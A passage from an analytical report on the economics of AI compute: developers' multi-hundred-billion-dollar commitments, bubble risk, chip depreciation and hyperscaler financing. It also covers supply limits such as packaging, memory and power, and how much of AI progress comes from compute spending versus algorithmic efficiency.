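| Broadcom (equipment leases) | $161.2 billion | not given | Only on a default |
| Google | $111.1 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | No, it must pay any shortfall |
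| Amazon | $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | No, on similar terms |
| SpaceX | up to $84.5 billion | to 2029 | Mostly, at 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only if Microsoft seriously breaches the contract |
| AMD | over $20 billion | not given | Not stated |

Anthropic told investors that it must pay for about 80% of the total whether or not it uses the capacity. That share consists of its contracts with Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Since the draft, the SpaceX deals have grown to as much as $120.5 billion and the total has risen by hundreds of billions, so the share Anthropic can cancel may have changed.

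Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a conference in December 2025 that the company has to order computing capacity years before it knows how much revenue it will earn. If it ordered too little, it would lose customers to competitors, and if it ordered too much, it could be unable to pay. He said that Anthropic therefore plans for growth near the tenth percentile of its forecasts, a level it expects to exceed about nine times out of ten. Anthropic has since committed to so much spending that the plan's safety depends on how well the company can forecast its own growth, and few companies have had to forecast growth this fast.

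OpenAI's best-known spending figure is an estimate rather than a commitment. In February 2026, the company told investors that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. A July presentation raised this to about $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). The February figure covered "compute" and the July one "computing power and infrastructure", so part of the 43% increase may come from a wider definition.

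Over the same months, OpenAI cut its forecast of the cash it would use between 2026 and 2030 from about $305 billion to $278 billion. Stan explains that OpenAI's spending can rise while its forecast cash use falls because its partners finance much of the construction. The plan also assumes that revenue will grow by about 77% a year, from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. If revenue fell short, OpenAI could drop any of the $856 billion it had not yet signed contracts for, though it already had about $665 billion of commitments at the end of 2025.

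Alphabet's $924 billion of purchase commitments is more than four times its expected capex for 2026. The company told investors it had signed multiyear agreements for infrastructure, inventory and energy, but did not say how much it could cancel. It had another $152 billion of obligations, including leases that had not yet begun. Alphabet is far better able to pay than the two developers, but some of what it is buying is for them to use. Adding its commitments to Anthropic's would count some of the same machines twice, because the $111.1 billion Anthropic has promised to Google will help pay for them.

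### Is it a bubble?

In a bubble, companies invest more than their future earnings can repay, though the technology may still be useful. Telephone and internet companies laid far too much cable in the late 1990s, and many of their investors lost money, although people later used the cable. The Fed compares the AI boom with that period and thinks the pace of AI investment may soon be faster.

The best evidence against a bubble is that chip rents rose about 30% in early 2026, since a glut would have pushed them down. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. The largest builders are also much richer than the telecoms companies were. The Fed notes that strong cash flow let them build without borrowing much until 2026, and they could stop building and remain profitable.

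On the other side, the developers still do not earn enough to cover their costs. OpenAI had an operating loss of $9.3 billion on revenue of $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic was close to breaking even, but its revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.07 in the second quarter to $1.72 in the third. Expensive short-term contracts explain part of that fall. If the fall continues after those contracts end, that would suggest compute is becoming less profitable for the company.

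The suppliers' profits are therefore weaker evidence than they look. When OpenAI pays Microsoft with investors' money, Microsoft earns a profit even though nobody has yet shown that customers will cover the cost. The hyperscalers also depend on very few large AI customers. Anthropic's commitments and OpenAI's plans come to more than $1.7 trillion, while the two companies' combined revenue in 2026 will probably be around $90 billion. The totals cover different periods, with Anthropic's commitments running to 2045, but the hyperscalers are counting on both developers to grow many times larger.

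Oracle is the most exposed of the five hyperscalers. It has $125 billion of debt and dwindling cash, and it may face a delay at a very large data center project in New Mexico. Malek told The Straits Times that if Oracle missed a payment, the trouble could spread to the rest of AI finance.

The evidence so far fits a boom in which demand is strong but has to keep growing very fast to repay what the companies have already promised. The Bank of England seems to hold a similar view. In its November *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank credits AI investment with supporting global growth and says that investors' changing expectations have so far done little damage outside their own markets. But it calls the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and says that stress in one part of the financial system is now more likely to spread to others.

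### How long does a chip stay useful?

Part of the debate over whether AI spending is a bubble concerns how many years a chip will earn money. In November 2025, Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, argued that large technology companies assume their chips will last too long. He estimated that they would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five at the start of 2025, citing the faster pace of AI development, while Alphabet still generally uses six.

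The table shows profit under two accounting choices and two possible outcomes for the cloud company that bought $6 billion of servers and rents them out for $1.5 billion a year. As before, the figures leave out running costs.

| $ billion | Profit in each of years 1–3 | Profit in years 4–6 combined | Six-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers earn rent for six years, depreciated over six | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
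| Servers earn rent for six years, depreciated over three | −0.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Servers earn rent for three years, depreciated over three | −0.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Servers earn rent for three years, depreciated over six | 0.5 | −3.0 | −1.5 |

The accounting choice changes only when the profit appears. The total depends on how long customers keep paying for the servers. Skeptics worry about the case in the last row, where the company reports a healthy profit for three years and then has to write off the remaining $3 billion at once. Until then, its accounts match those in the first row.

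Writing off equipment sooner could greatly increase the hyperscalers' annual depreciation. If servers and networking equipment make up 65% of the roughly $730 billion that the four largest plan to spend in 2026, as they do in Alphabet's technical infrastructure, that equipment will cost about $475 billion. Depreciating it over three years instead of six would raise the annual expense from about $79 billion to $158 billion. These figures cover only one year's purchases.

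Most chips still work after three years, but the rent they earn falls because newer chips do the same work for less money. Owners retire a chip when its rent no longer covers electricity and upkeep. Computing per dollar has historically risen by about 30% a year. If rents fell to match, a chip's rent would drop by about 23% a year, to 46% of its original level after three years and 21% after six. A six-year life would then be reasonable if running costs were below a fifth of the original rent.

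Even so, the usual accounting would overstate early profits. With rents falling at that rate, a chip would earn 69% of its six-year rent in the first three years, but equal yearly depreciation would charge only half of its cost to those years. The skeptics can therefore be right that reported profits are too high, even if the chips last as long as the companies say.

The rise in chip rents in 2026 supports the companies for now, since it shows that customers still want older chips when new ones are scarce. It is weak evidence about 2029, when owners will be trying to rent out far more chips. Long contracts pass some of this risk from the owners to the tenants. Anthropic has to pay for its leased equipment for five years, even if better chips appear in the second year. SpaceX has less protection as an owner, because its chips could be returned after 90 days.

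### How much growth the hyperscalers could finance

How fast capex grows determines how much outside money the hyperscalers need. Suppose cash flow and capex cross at $800 billion a year, about the pace of the four largest companies' capex in the third quarter of 2026. The table shows the yearly gap if cash flow keeps growing by 23%.

| $ billion a year | Cash flow | Capex growing 35% | Gap | Capex growing 70% | Gap |
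|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the crossing | 800 | 800 | 0 | 800 | 0 |
| One year later | 984 | 1,080 | 96 | 1,360 | 376 |
| Two years later | 1,210 | 1,458 | 248 | 2,312 | 1,102 |

Fitzgerald's forecast of $1 trillion for 2027 implies growth of roughly 35%. The hyperscalers could probably finance that, since even the second year's funding gap is smaller than the $305 billion of bonds that the Bank of England expects them to sell in 2026. At 70% growth, they would need to raise about $1.1 trillion in the second year. This may not be impossible, since Goldman Sachs expects the whole technology sector to borrow $1.2 trillion in 2027, but the hyperscalers would have to raise more each year.

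These figures are somewhat too favorable, because operating cash flow also has to pay for dividends, share buybacks and acquisitions. But the companies have savings, and their cash flow would grow faster than 23% if the new data centers earned as much as the companies hope. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October that "we can fund this plan."

Lenders had expected to finance much of the spending. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half coming from outside sources, mostly as debt. Morgan Stanley's forecast, reproduced in the Bank of England's *All chips in!*, was $2.9 trillion from 2025 to 2028, $1.5 trillion of it from outside. That included $800 billion of private credit, which is lending by investment funds rather than banks or the public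 bond market. Morgan Stanley's total now looks low, because the four largest companies alone may spend over $2.1 trillion on capex by the end of 2027, although not all of that is for AI.

Outside money is less dependable than cash flow, because lenders can change their minds quickly. Malek thinks even a moderate slowdown in construction or disappointing revenue could cause a shock in financial markets. The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data center developers and others involved in the financing. Pension funds, insurers and mutual funds could also lose money.

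A loss of confidence would affect some borrowers much more than others. Microsoft still had positive free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, and Amazon could close most of its cash shortfall by building less. A data center developer with an expiring loan cannot avoid refinancing that way, and the Bank of England notes that weaker borrowers already face higher costs when they refinance.

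## How much computing power does the money buy, and what limits it?

The computing power that companies buy each year has grown faster than their spending, because each dollar buys more computing than it did the year before. Hyperscaler capex has grown by about 70% a year, and Epoch AI puts the historical gain in computing per dollar from better chips at about 30% a year. At those rates, purchases of computing power grow about 2.2-fold a year (1.70 × 1.30).

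Newer data suggest that chips have improved faster than that. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI divided the total peak performance of the AI chips sold, covering 24 types, by their total cost. Performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year after adjusting for inflation (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), or 45% before. Combining the 45% rate with the growth in capex, which is also not adjusted for inflation, implies that purchases of computing power grow about 2.5-fold a year.

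Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved from Nvidia's H100 to its Blackwell generation. The table adds up Epoch AI's quarterly data by year to separate the effect of higher spending from that of better chips.

| | Spending on AI chips (2025 dollars) | Growth in spending | Gain in performance per dollar | Growth in computing power sold |
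|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $39 billion | – | – | – |
| 2024 | $120 billion | 3.1-fold | 23% | 3.8-fold |
| 2025 | $196 billion | 1.6-fold | 91% | 3.1-fold |

Higher spending accounted for most of the growth in computing power in 2024, but better chips contributed more in 2025. The growth figure for 2025 is higher than the 2.7-fold increase that Epoch AI found when it counted in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's count treats Nvidia's B300 chip as no faster than the earlier B200, while the newer generation is rated considerably higher in the price data.

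Chips are also only part of the cost of a data center. The $196 billion spent on them in 2025 was about a quarter of the $726 billion that Dell'Oro counted as data center capex worldwide. Suppose chips make up half the cost of an AI data center and come to provide 49% more computing per dollar, while the other costs per unit of computing stay the same. A unit that used to cost $1 then costs 0.50 ÷ 1.49 + 0.50, or about $0.84, so a dollar buys only 20% more computing. In practice, some of the other costs fall too, because newer chips need less power and space for the same work, so the gain per dollar of capex is probably between 20% and 49%.

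### Growth in the world's computing power

Estimates of how fast the world's computing power is growing range from 2.5-fold to 4.6-fold a year, because they cover different periods and measure different things.

| What grew | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the chips sold each quarter | 2022–2025 | 3.3-fold |
| Computing power of the chips sold each quarter | since 2024 | 2.5-fold |
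| Computing power of all chips sold to date | 2025 | about 3-fold |
| Computing power of all chips sold to date | year to mid-2026 | 2.6-fold |
| Capacity of all chips sold to date to run AI agents | year to mid-2026 | 4.6-fold |

The 2.5-fold rate comes from *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Josh You, 2026). It matches the calculation from capex and chip prices, but the match is partly luck, since the hyperscalers are not the only chip buyers and their capex also pays for much else. The 3.3-fold rate, an older Epoch AI estimate with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1, implies a doubling every seven months.

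These two rates differ mostly because the older estimate includes 2023, when the computing power of chips sold grew about sixfold. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may only be a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026, according to Epoch AI.

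The total stock of chips can grow faster than yearly purchases for a while. It tripled in 2025, to about 20 million H100-equivalents, so companies must have bought about 13 million that year. If they buy 2.5 times as many in 2026, the stock will reach about 53 million, or about 2.7 times the 2025 total. If purchases keep growing 2.5-fold each year, the stock's growth will gradually slow toward that rate.

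### Why capacity for agents grew faster

The 4.6-fold figure, from Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, measures growth in how much agent work the world's chips could do. The index behind it, which Li describes in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as the number of arithmetic operations they can perform.

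Memory matters because a language model produces text one token, or word fragment, at a time. Suppose an H100 runs a model with 50 billion parameters, the internal numbers set in training, and stores each in one byte. The chip has to read all 50 billion bytes from memory for every token. It can read about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, which allows 67 tokens a second for a single user. Each token takes only about 100 billion arithmetic operations, and the chip can perform nearly 2,000 trillion a second, enough for almost 20,000 tokens. Its arithmetic units are therefore idle almost all the time.

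Serving many users at once makes better use of the chip, because one pass through memory can produce a token for each of them. But each conversation also has its own stored data, which takes up more memory as the conversation gets longer. Agents have long sessions, and SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, finds that these strain the chips' fast memory, so operators have to move some of the data to slower memory or disks.

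Newer chips have larger, faster memories and better connections to one another, so they improve on older chips more at running agents than at arithmetic alone. Arithmetic capacity is the better guide to how large a training run the world could carry out, and Li's index to how many agents it could run. Even the faster growth in capacity to run agents may not meet demand. Sevilla finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, which fits the rise in chip rents in early 2026.

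### Packaging and memory

Firms can buy computing power only as fast as the industry can make chips and put them into use. Chip packaging and high-bandwidth memory seem to be the tightest limits now, followed by electric power and then construction time. The evidence for this order is stronger for 2025 than for 2026.

An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the calculations, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which hold the data. Advanced packaging joins the two with very fine wiring. Every chip needs all three, so the scarcest one limits how many can be made. If there are enough logic dies for 10 million chips, enough memory for 8 million and enough packaging for 7 million, the industry can make only 7 million. In that case, a company that pays more for logic dies gets no extra chips, and one that pays more for packaging mostly takes chips from other buyers until someone builds another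 packaging line.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies packaging and high-bandwidth memory, not logic dies, as the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025. Even so, Broadcom, which produces Google's chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter. Epoch AI estimates that the combined computing power of the chips shipped doubled, to 2 million H100-equivalents, because Broadcom also moved to a more powerful chip. This shows that packaging capacity can expand, although some of Broadcom's increase may have come from suppliers' capacity that other chip designers would otherwise have used.

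The main evidence from 2026 that memory supply limits computing power is the sharp rise in server memory prices. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips, and they also make ordinary memory. Producing more of one leaves less factory space for the other, so demand for AI chips can raise the price of ordinary servers too. New memory factories take years to build, so more money cannot quickly raise output.

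### Electricity

By July 2026, AI data centers were using tens of gigawatts of electricity, comparable to New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In January, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* had reported that the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City consumes. The January figure is close to what the chips alone would draw at full load, but data centers also need power for cooling, networking and other equipment.

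OpenAI's data centers give a rough idea of the total power needed per chip. They had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that they held about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, which works out to about 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then would need about 22 gigawatts. By the same estimates, the figure was about 2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent in 2023, so the computing power from each kilowatt has grown by about a third a year.

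If the world's stock of computing power grows 2.7-fold in 2026 and energy efficiency improves by another third, the chips will need about twice as much electricity as a year earlier. The increase would be roughly 22 gigawatts, and the largest data centers today use about one gigawatt each. Grid connections can take years, so some builders generate their own power with gas turbines.

Electricity does not yet seem to limit computing power as much as chip supply does. If it did, chips would pile up with nowhere to run them. Instead, the cloud company CoreWeave cut the time it needs to install new hardware from about three months in May 2025 to weeks by the end of the year. However, CoreWeave is only one company and may have had unusually good access to power.

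### Construction time

A data center with a gigawatt of capacity takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated in November 2026). A company that wants such a site in late 2028 therefore has to start now, before it knows which chips it will install or how many customers it will have. Planning ahead eases this limit on growth, but a company that plans too little capacity cannot quickly make up the shortfall.

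So far, the largest sites have grown faster than the industry as a whole. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was 80,000 H100-equivalents. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 held the record in November 2026 with an estimated 1.5 million. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028, but the record would have to reach 6 million by then to keep doubling every seven months. Growth at the largest sites will therefore slow unless another site overtakes Hyperion.

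Delays are already holding back some spending. Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion, less than 3% of its planned capex. Fitzgerald attributes the cut to late deliveries of outside capacity. The limit was physical rather than financial, though it is not clear whether buildings, power or equipment arrived late.

The delay between buying a chip and using it also matters more when purchases are growing fast. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in operation if chips took three months to come into use, but only about 12 million if they took six. The extra three months would have left a fifth of the total unused.

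### How long the largest developers can outgrow the industry

OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their computing power faster than the world total, partly by taking a larger share of it. They cannot do this indefinitely. Epoch AI illustrates the limit by supposing that the two developers together hold 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their computing power each year while the world total triples. Their share after *t* years is then:

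Share = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^*t*

| Years from now | Share of the two developers | Growth in everyone else's computing power that year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | – |
| 1 | 27% | 2.8-fold |
| 2 | 36% | 2.6-fold |
| 3 | 47% | 2.4-fold |
| 4 | 63% | 2.1-fold |
| 5 | 84% | 1.3-fold |

The two developers' share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 100% after about five and a half. From then on, they can grow only as fast as total supply. The last column, which is not part of Epoch AI's example, shows that by the fifth year everyone else's computing power would grow by only about 30%, after more than doubling annually in earlier years. Companies that need chips for advertising, cloud customers or their own models would probably bid up the price long before that.

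The assumption of threefold world growth now looks too high. If the total grows 2.5-fold a year, as recent sales data suggest, the two developers' share doubles in a year and a half and reaches 100% in about three and a half years. Fourfold growth for the developers still looks reasonable, because Epoch AI's November estimates have compute spending growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, and each dollar also buys more computing over time.

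Once the headroom is gone, the developers could keep quadrupling their compute every year only if the whole industry did too. With chips improving by 30% to 49% a year, spending would have to multiply by 2.7 to 3.1 each year. From $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $7 trillion to $9.5 trillion in 2029, or roughly 6% to 9% of current world economic output. Epoch AI concludes that this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

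This argument is about how fast compute can grow. Epoch AI does not expect AI progress to stop when the headroom runs out, since developers could still improve their models with the compute they had. Growth in compute might slow well before that point if developers could not pay for it or if the owners of the remaining chips refused to rent them out.

### What would happen if spending stopped growing

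The world's computing power would keep growing for years even if companies stopped raising their budgets. If the stock has just tripled to 20 million H100-equivalents, companies bought about 13.3 million of them in the past year. If spending then stays flat while chips improve by 30% a year, they will buy 17.3 million, 22.5 million and 29.3 million over the next three years. The table adds these purchases to the stock and compares the result with two other cases.

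| Stock, in million H100-equivalents | Flat spending, chips improve 30% a year | Flat spending, chips improve 49% a year | Purchases grow 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| After one year | 37 (×1.9) | 40 (×2.0) | 53 (×2.7) |
| After two years | 60 (×1.6) | 69 (×1.7) | 137 (×2.6) |
| After three years | 89 (×1.5) | 114 (×1.6) | 345 (×2.5) |

If spending stays flat, the stock of computing power still grows about 4.5-fold in three years if chips improve 30% a year, or 5.7-fold if they improve as fast as they did from 2023 to 2025. If purchases keep growing at the recent rate, the stock grows about 17-fold. Freezing budgets would therefore greatly slow the growth of computing power but not stop it. With chips improving 30% a year, the stock's annual growth would gradually fall toward 30%.

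The calculation ignores chips being retired, but this would make little difference over three years because most of the chips are new. Companies had bought only about 6.7 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents before the past year. Even if they scrapped all of those by the third year, the stock would reach about 82 million.

More importantly, the calculation assumes that every chip works from the day of purchase, that memory and other parts do not become more expensive, and that enough power is available. Even if each unit of computing needed half as much electricity after three years, 4.5 times as much computing would need more than twice the power.

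The assumed improvement in chips may depend on growing budgets. Nvidia and its suppliers pay for new designs and factories because they expect to sell more each year, and they might invest less if their sales stopped growing. But spending on chips in the last quarter of 2025 was 23% above that year's average, so freezing spending at the fourth-quarter level would buy more computing power than the table shows.

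## How much of AI's progress does the spending explain?

Spending explains much of AI's recent progress, though bigger training runs account for less of it than one would expect from the budgets. By most estimates, about half or more of the progress came from better algorithms. But developers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which use much of the computing power they pay for. The share of progress due to spending therefore depends on how many of those improvements developers could have found without the spending.

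### Scaling laws

In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Its average error at this task is called its loss. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and several colleagues found that loss falls smoothly as training compute grows. The relationship is a power law:

Reducible error ∝ compute^−0.05

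Reducible error is the part of the loss that a better model could remove. Some loss always remains, because nobody can predict every word a person will write.

Because the exponent is small, reducing the error takes large increases in compute. To cut the error by 10%, a developer has to multiply its compute by a factor *m* for which *m*^−0.05 = 0.9, which is about eight. Another 10% cut takes another eightfold increase, and halving the error takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. If nothing else improved, a developer whose compute grew fourfold a year would reduce its error by only about 7% a year.

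The law gave developers a reason to spend, because they could use it to predict roughly how much a larger training run would lower the loss. It did not predict what the model would then be able to do, and it described only pretraining.

### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

Until 2024, developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for all the later stages of training, known as post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Around September 2024, they learned to get much more out of reinforcement learning, one of those later stages. This produced reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before they answer. Developers can therefore also improve a finished model's answers by having it work through more steps, which uses more compute for inference.

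Epoch AI estimates that tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. When post-training was about 1% of a run, tripling it raised the cost of the run by only about 2%. This source of progress could not stay cheap. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could multiply post-training compute by ten every four months. At that rate, it would match pretraining compute in eight months, and tripling it again would then double the cost of the run.

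Loss data that OpenAI and Anthropic released in late 2026 show how much models improved without better pretraining. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The table also gives each model's score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many standard tests. The numbers come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's article. Each company measured loss on its own text, so the two companies' losses are not comparable.

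| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Anthropic Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

The reasoning model o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points below it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5's larger size, nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning. Pachocki puts more weight on pretraining and argues that the other methods mostly harness intelligence that pretraining has already produced.

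Progress also sped up in those years. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning. Larger training runs cannot explain this, since most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute.

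Pretraining has since begun to improve quickly again. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, find that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Capability scores did not speed up as much, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI measured the loss on a small amount of its own code, so part of the change may come from the test itself. The loss figures also don't show what caused the faster fall, because larger runs and better algorithms both lower the loss.

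### Effective compute

Researchers combine the effects of hardware and algorithms in a measure called effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less compute to reach the same capability. If a developer trains with four times as much compute as a year ago, and better algorithms cut the compute required for a given result to a sixth, its effective compute has grown 24-fold.

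The sixfold figure is the central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). The fourfold figure is a round number close to recent growth at the largest developers. Because the two factors multiply, their contributions can be compared only on a logarithmic scale, where physical compute accounts for ln 4 ÷ ln 24, or about 44%, of the growth.

Some of the growth in physical compute comes from better chips. Between 2023 and 2025, a dollar bought about 45% more computing each year, so a developer could quadruple its compute in a year by spending about 2.8 times as much.

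| Source of growth | Growth per year | Natural logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher spending | 2.8-fold | 1.01 | 32% |
| More computing per dollar | 1.45-fold | 0.37 | 12% |
| Better algorithms | 6-fold | 1.79 | 56% |
| Effective compute | 24-fold | 3.18 | 100% |

On these figures, higher spending on compute directly supplies about a third of the growth in effective compute. That would be its full contribution if the better algorithms had appeared anyway. If those algorithms depended entirely on compute for experiments, compute would account for all of the growth, and higher spending would account for 73% of it (1.01 ÷ 1.39). The true share is probably between a third and three-quarters. Spending on salaries also helps produce better algorithms, so including it would raise the share from the lower figure.

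### Where the sixfold estimate comes from

Ho and colleagues first put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks, or standard tests. They needed such a scale because developers stop using a test once most models can pass it, so old and new models rarely take the same tests. For each model and test, they assumed that:

Score = *S*(slope × (capability − difficulty))

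*S* is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores at once. The estimated capability is 1.60 for GPT-4, 2.09 for GPT-4.5 and 2.65 for GPT-5.

The next step is to separate compute from algorithms:

Capability = *k* × ln(training FLOP) + *b*

Here *k* measures how much capability rises with compute, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimated *k* from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with four models that differed in size but used the same methods and data. The average *k* was 0.168, so ten times the compute raises capability by about 0.39 points. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or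 about six, each year.

A rough check puts compute's share at 46%, close to the 44% above. The best models gained about 0.55 points a year, and the 0.297 points not attributed to compute are 54% of that.

The estimate depends heavily on *k*, and the three Llama generations disagree about it.

| Llama generation | *k* | Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
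| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. They also calculated the yearly gain for the models with the best algorithms at each date, rather than the most capable ones, and got ninefold. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) used another method and got about 3.5-fold. With compute growing fourfold a year, compute accounts for 53% of progress if the algorithmic gain is 3.5-fold, 39% if it is ninefold and 32% if it is twentyfold.

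The growth of compute is uncertain too. Epoch AI puts growth in the compute used for the largest training runs at fivefold a year, which would raise compute's share of progress from 44% to 47%. But the largest runs did not always produce the best models. If the leading models' training compute only tripled in two and a half years, or grew by about 55% a year, compute's share would fall to 20%.

Another problem is that *b* includes every gain that the final run's compute doesn't explain, such as gains from better data and from data the developer generated with other models. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models, which learn from the output of larger ones, because their own training compute is misleadingly small. Generated training data causes a similar problem for other models, so some of what looks like algorithmic progress is really compute used outside the final run.

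### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

Anthropic's Kaplan wrote on December 4, 2026, that algorithmic progress had dominated capability growth in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, according to 机器之心.

*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified that the limit of 10^26 FLOP includes reinforcement learning. The limit applies to most Claude models but not all, and Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply to the post that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more compute.

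Under the assumptions used earlier for GPT-4o, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $190 million, or about 1% of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense in the first nine months of 2026. The lower efficiency of reinforcement learning might raise the share to 2% or 3%. Even several runs of this size would leave most of the money for experiments, data generation and serving customers.

Both of Kaplan's statements can therefore be true. Suppose a developer plans a $200 million training run and first tests 200 ideas in experiments that cost $2 million each. Ten of the ideas work, and each improves efficiency by 10%. Together they improve it 2.6-fold (1.1^10), so the final run matches one that would have cost about $520 million with the old algorithms. Anyone who looked only at the final run would see no increase in compute and a large algorithmic gain. But the developer has spent $600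 million, three times the cost of the final run. It can also use the ten improvements in later models.

Kaplan expects final runs to become even less informative. He thinks that as AI makes research more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even if it didn't limit the pace of its research.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5, released early that year. Each earlier generation of GPT had used around 100 times as much compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue that trend.

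GPT-4.5's results are consistent with scaling still working. The model used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow used eight Llama 3 models of different sizes to estimate what such an increase should achieve, and found that GPT-4.5 performed on or above the trend. By Ho and colleagues' figures, ten times the compute should add 0.39 points, and GPT-4.5 scored 0.49 points above GPT-4, so scale alone could account for about 80% of the gain. GPT-5 then added another 0.56 points with less compute.

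Epoch AI uses a hypothetical example to illustrate why OpenAI changed course. If GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, the new techniques could have given the same performance with only $20 million of pretraining and the same post-training spending. These are round numbers, and the earlier hardware-based estimate for GPT-4.5 was about $390 million, but the possible saving was large either way.

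OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time and the compute for experiments, because larger models take longer to run through the tasks used in reinforcement learning. Competition also gave OpenAI a reason not to wait. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model.

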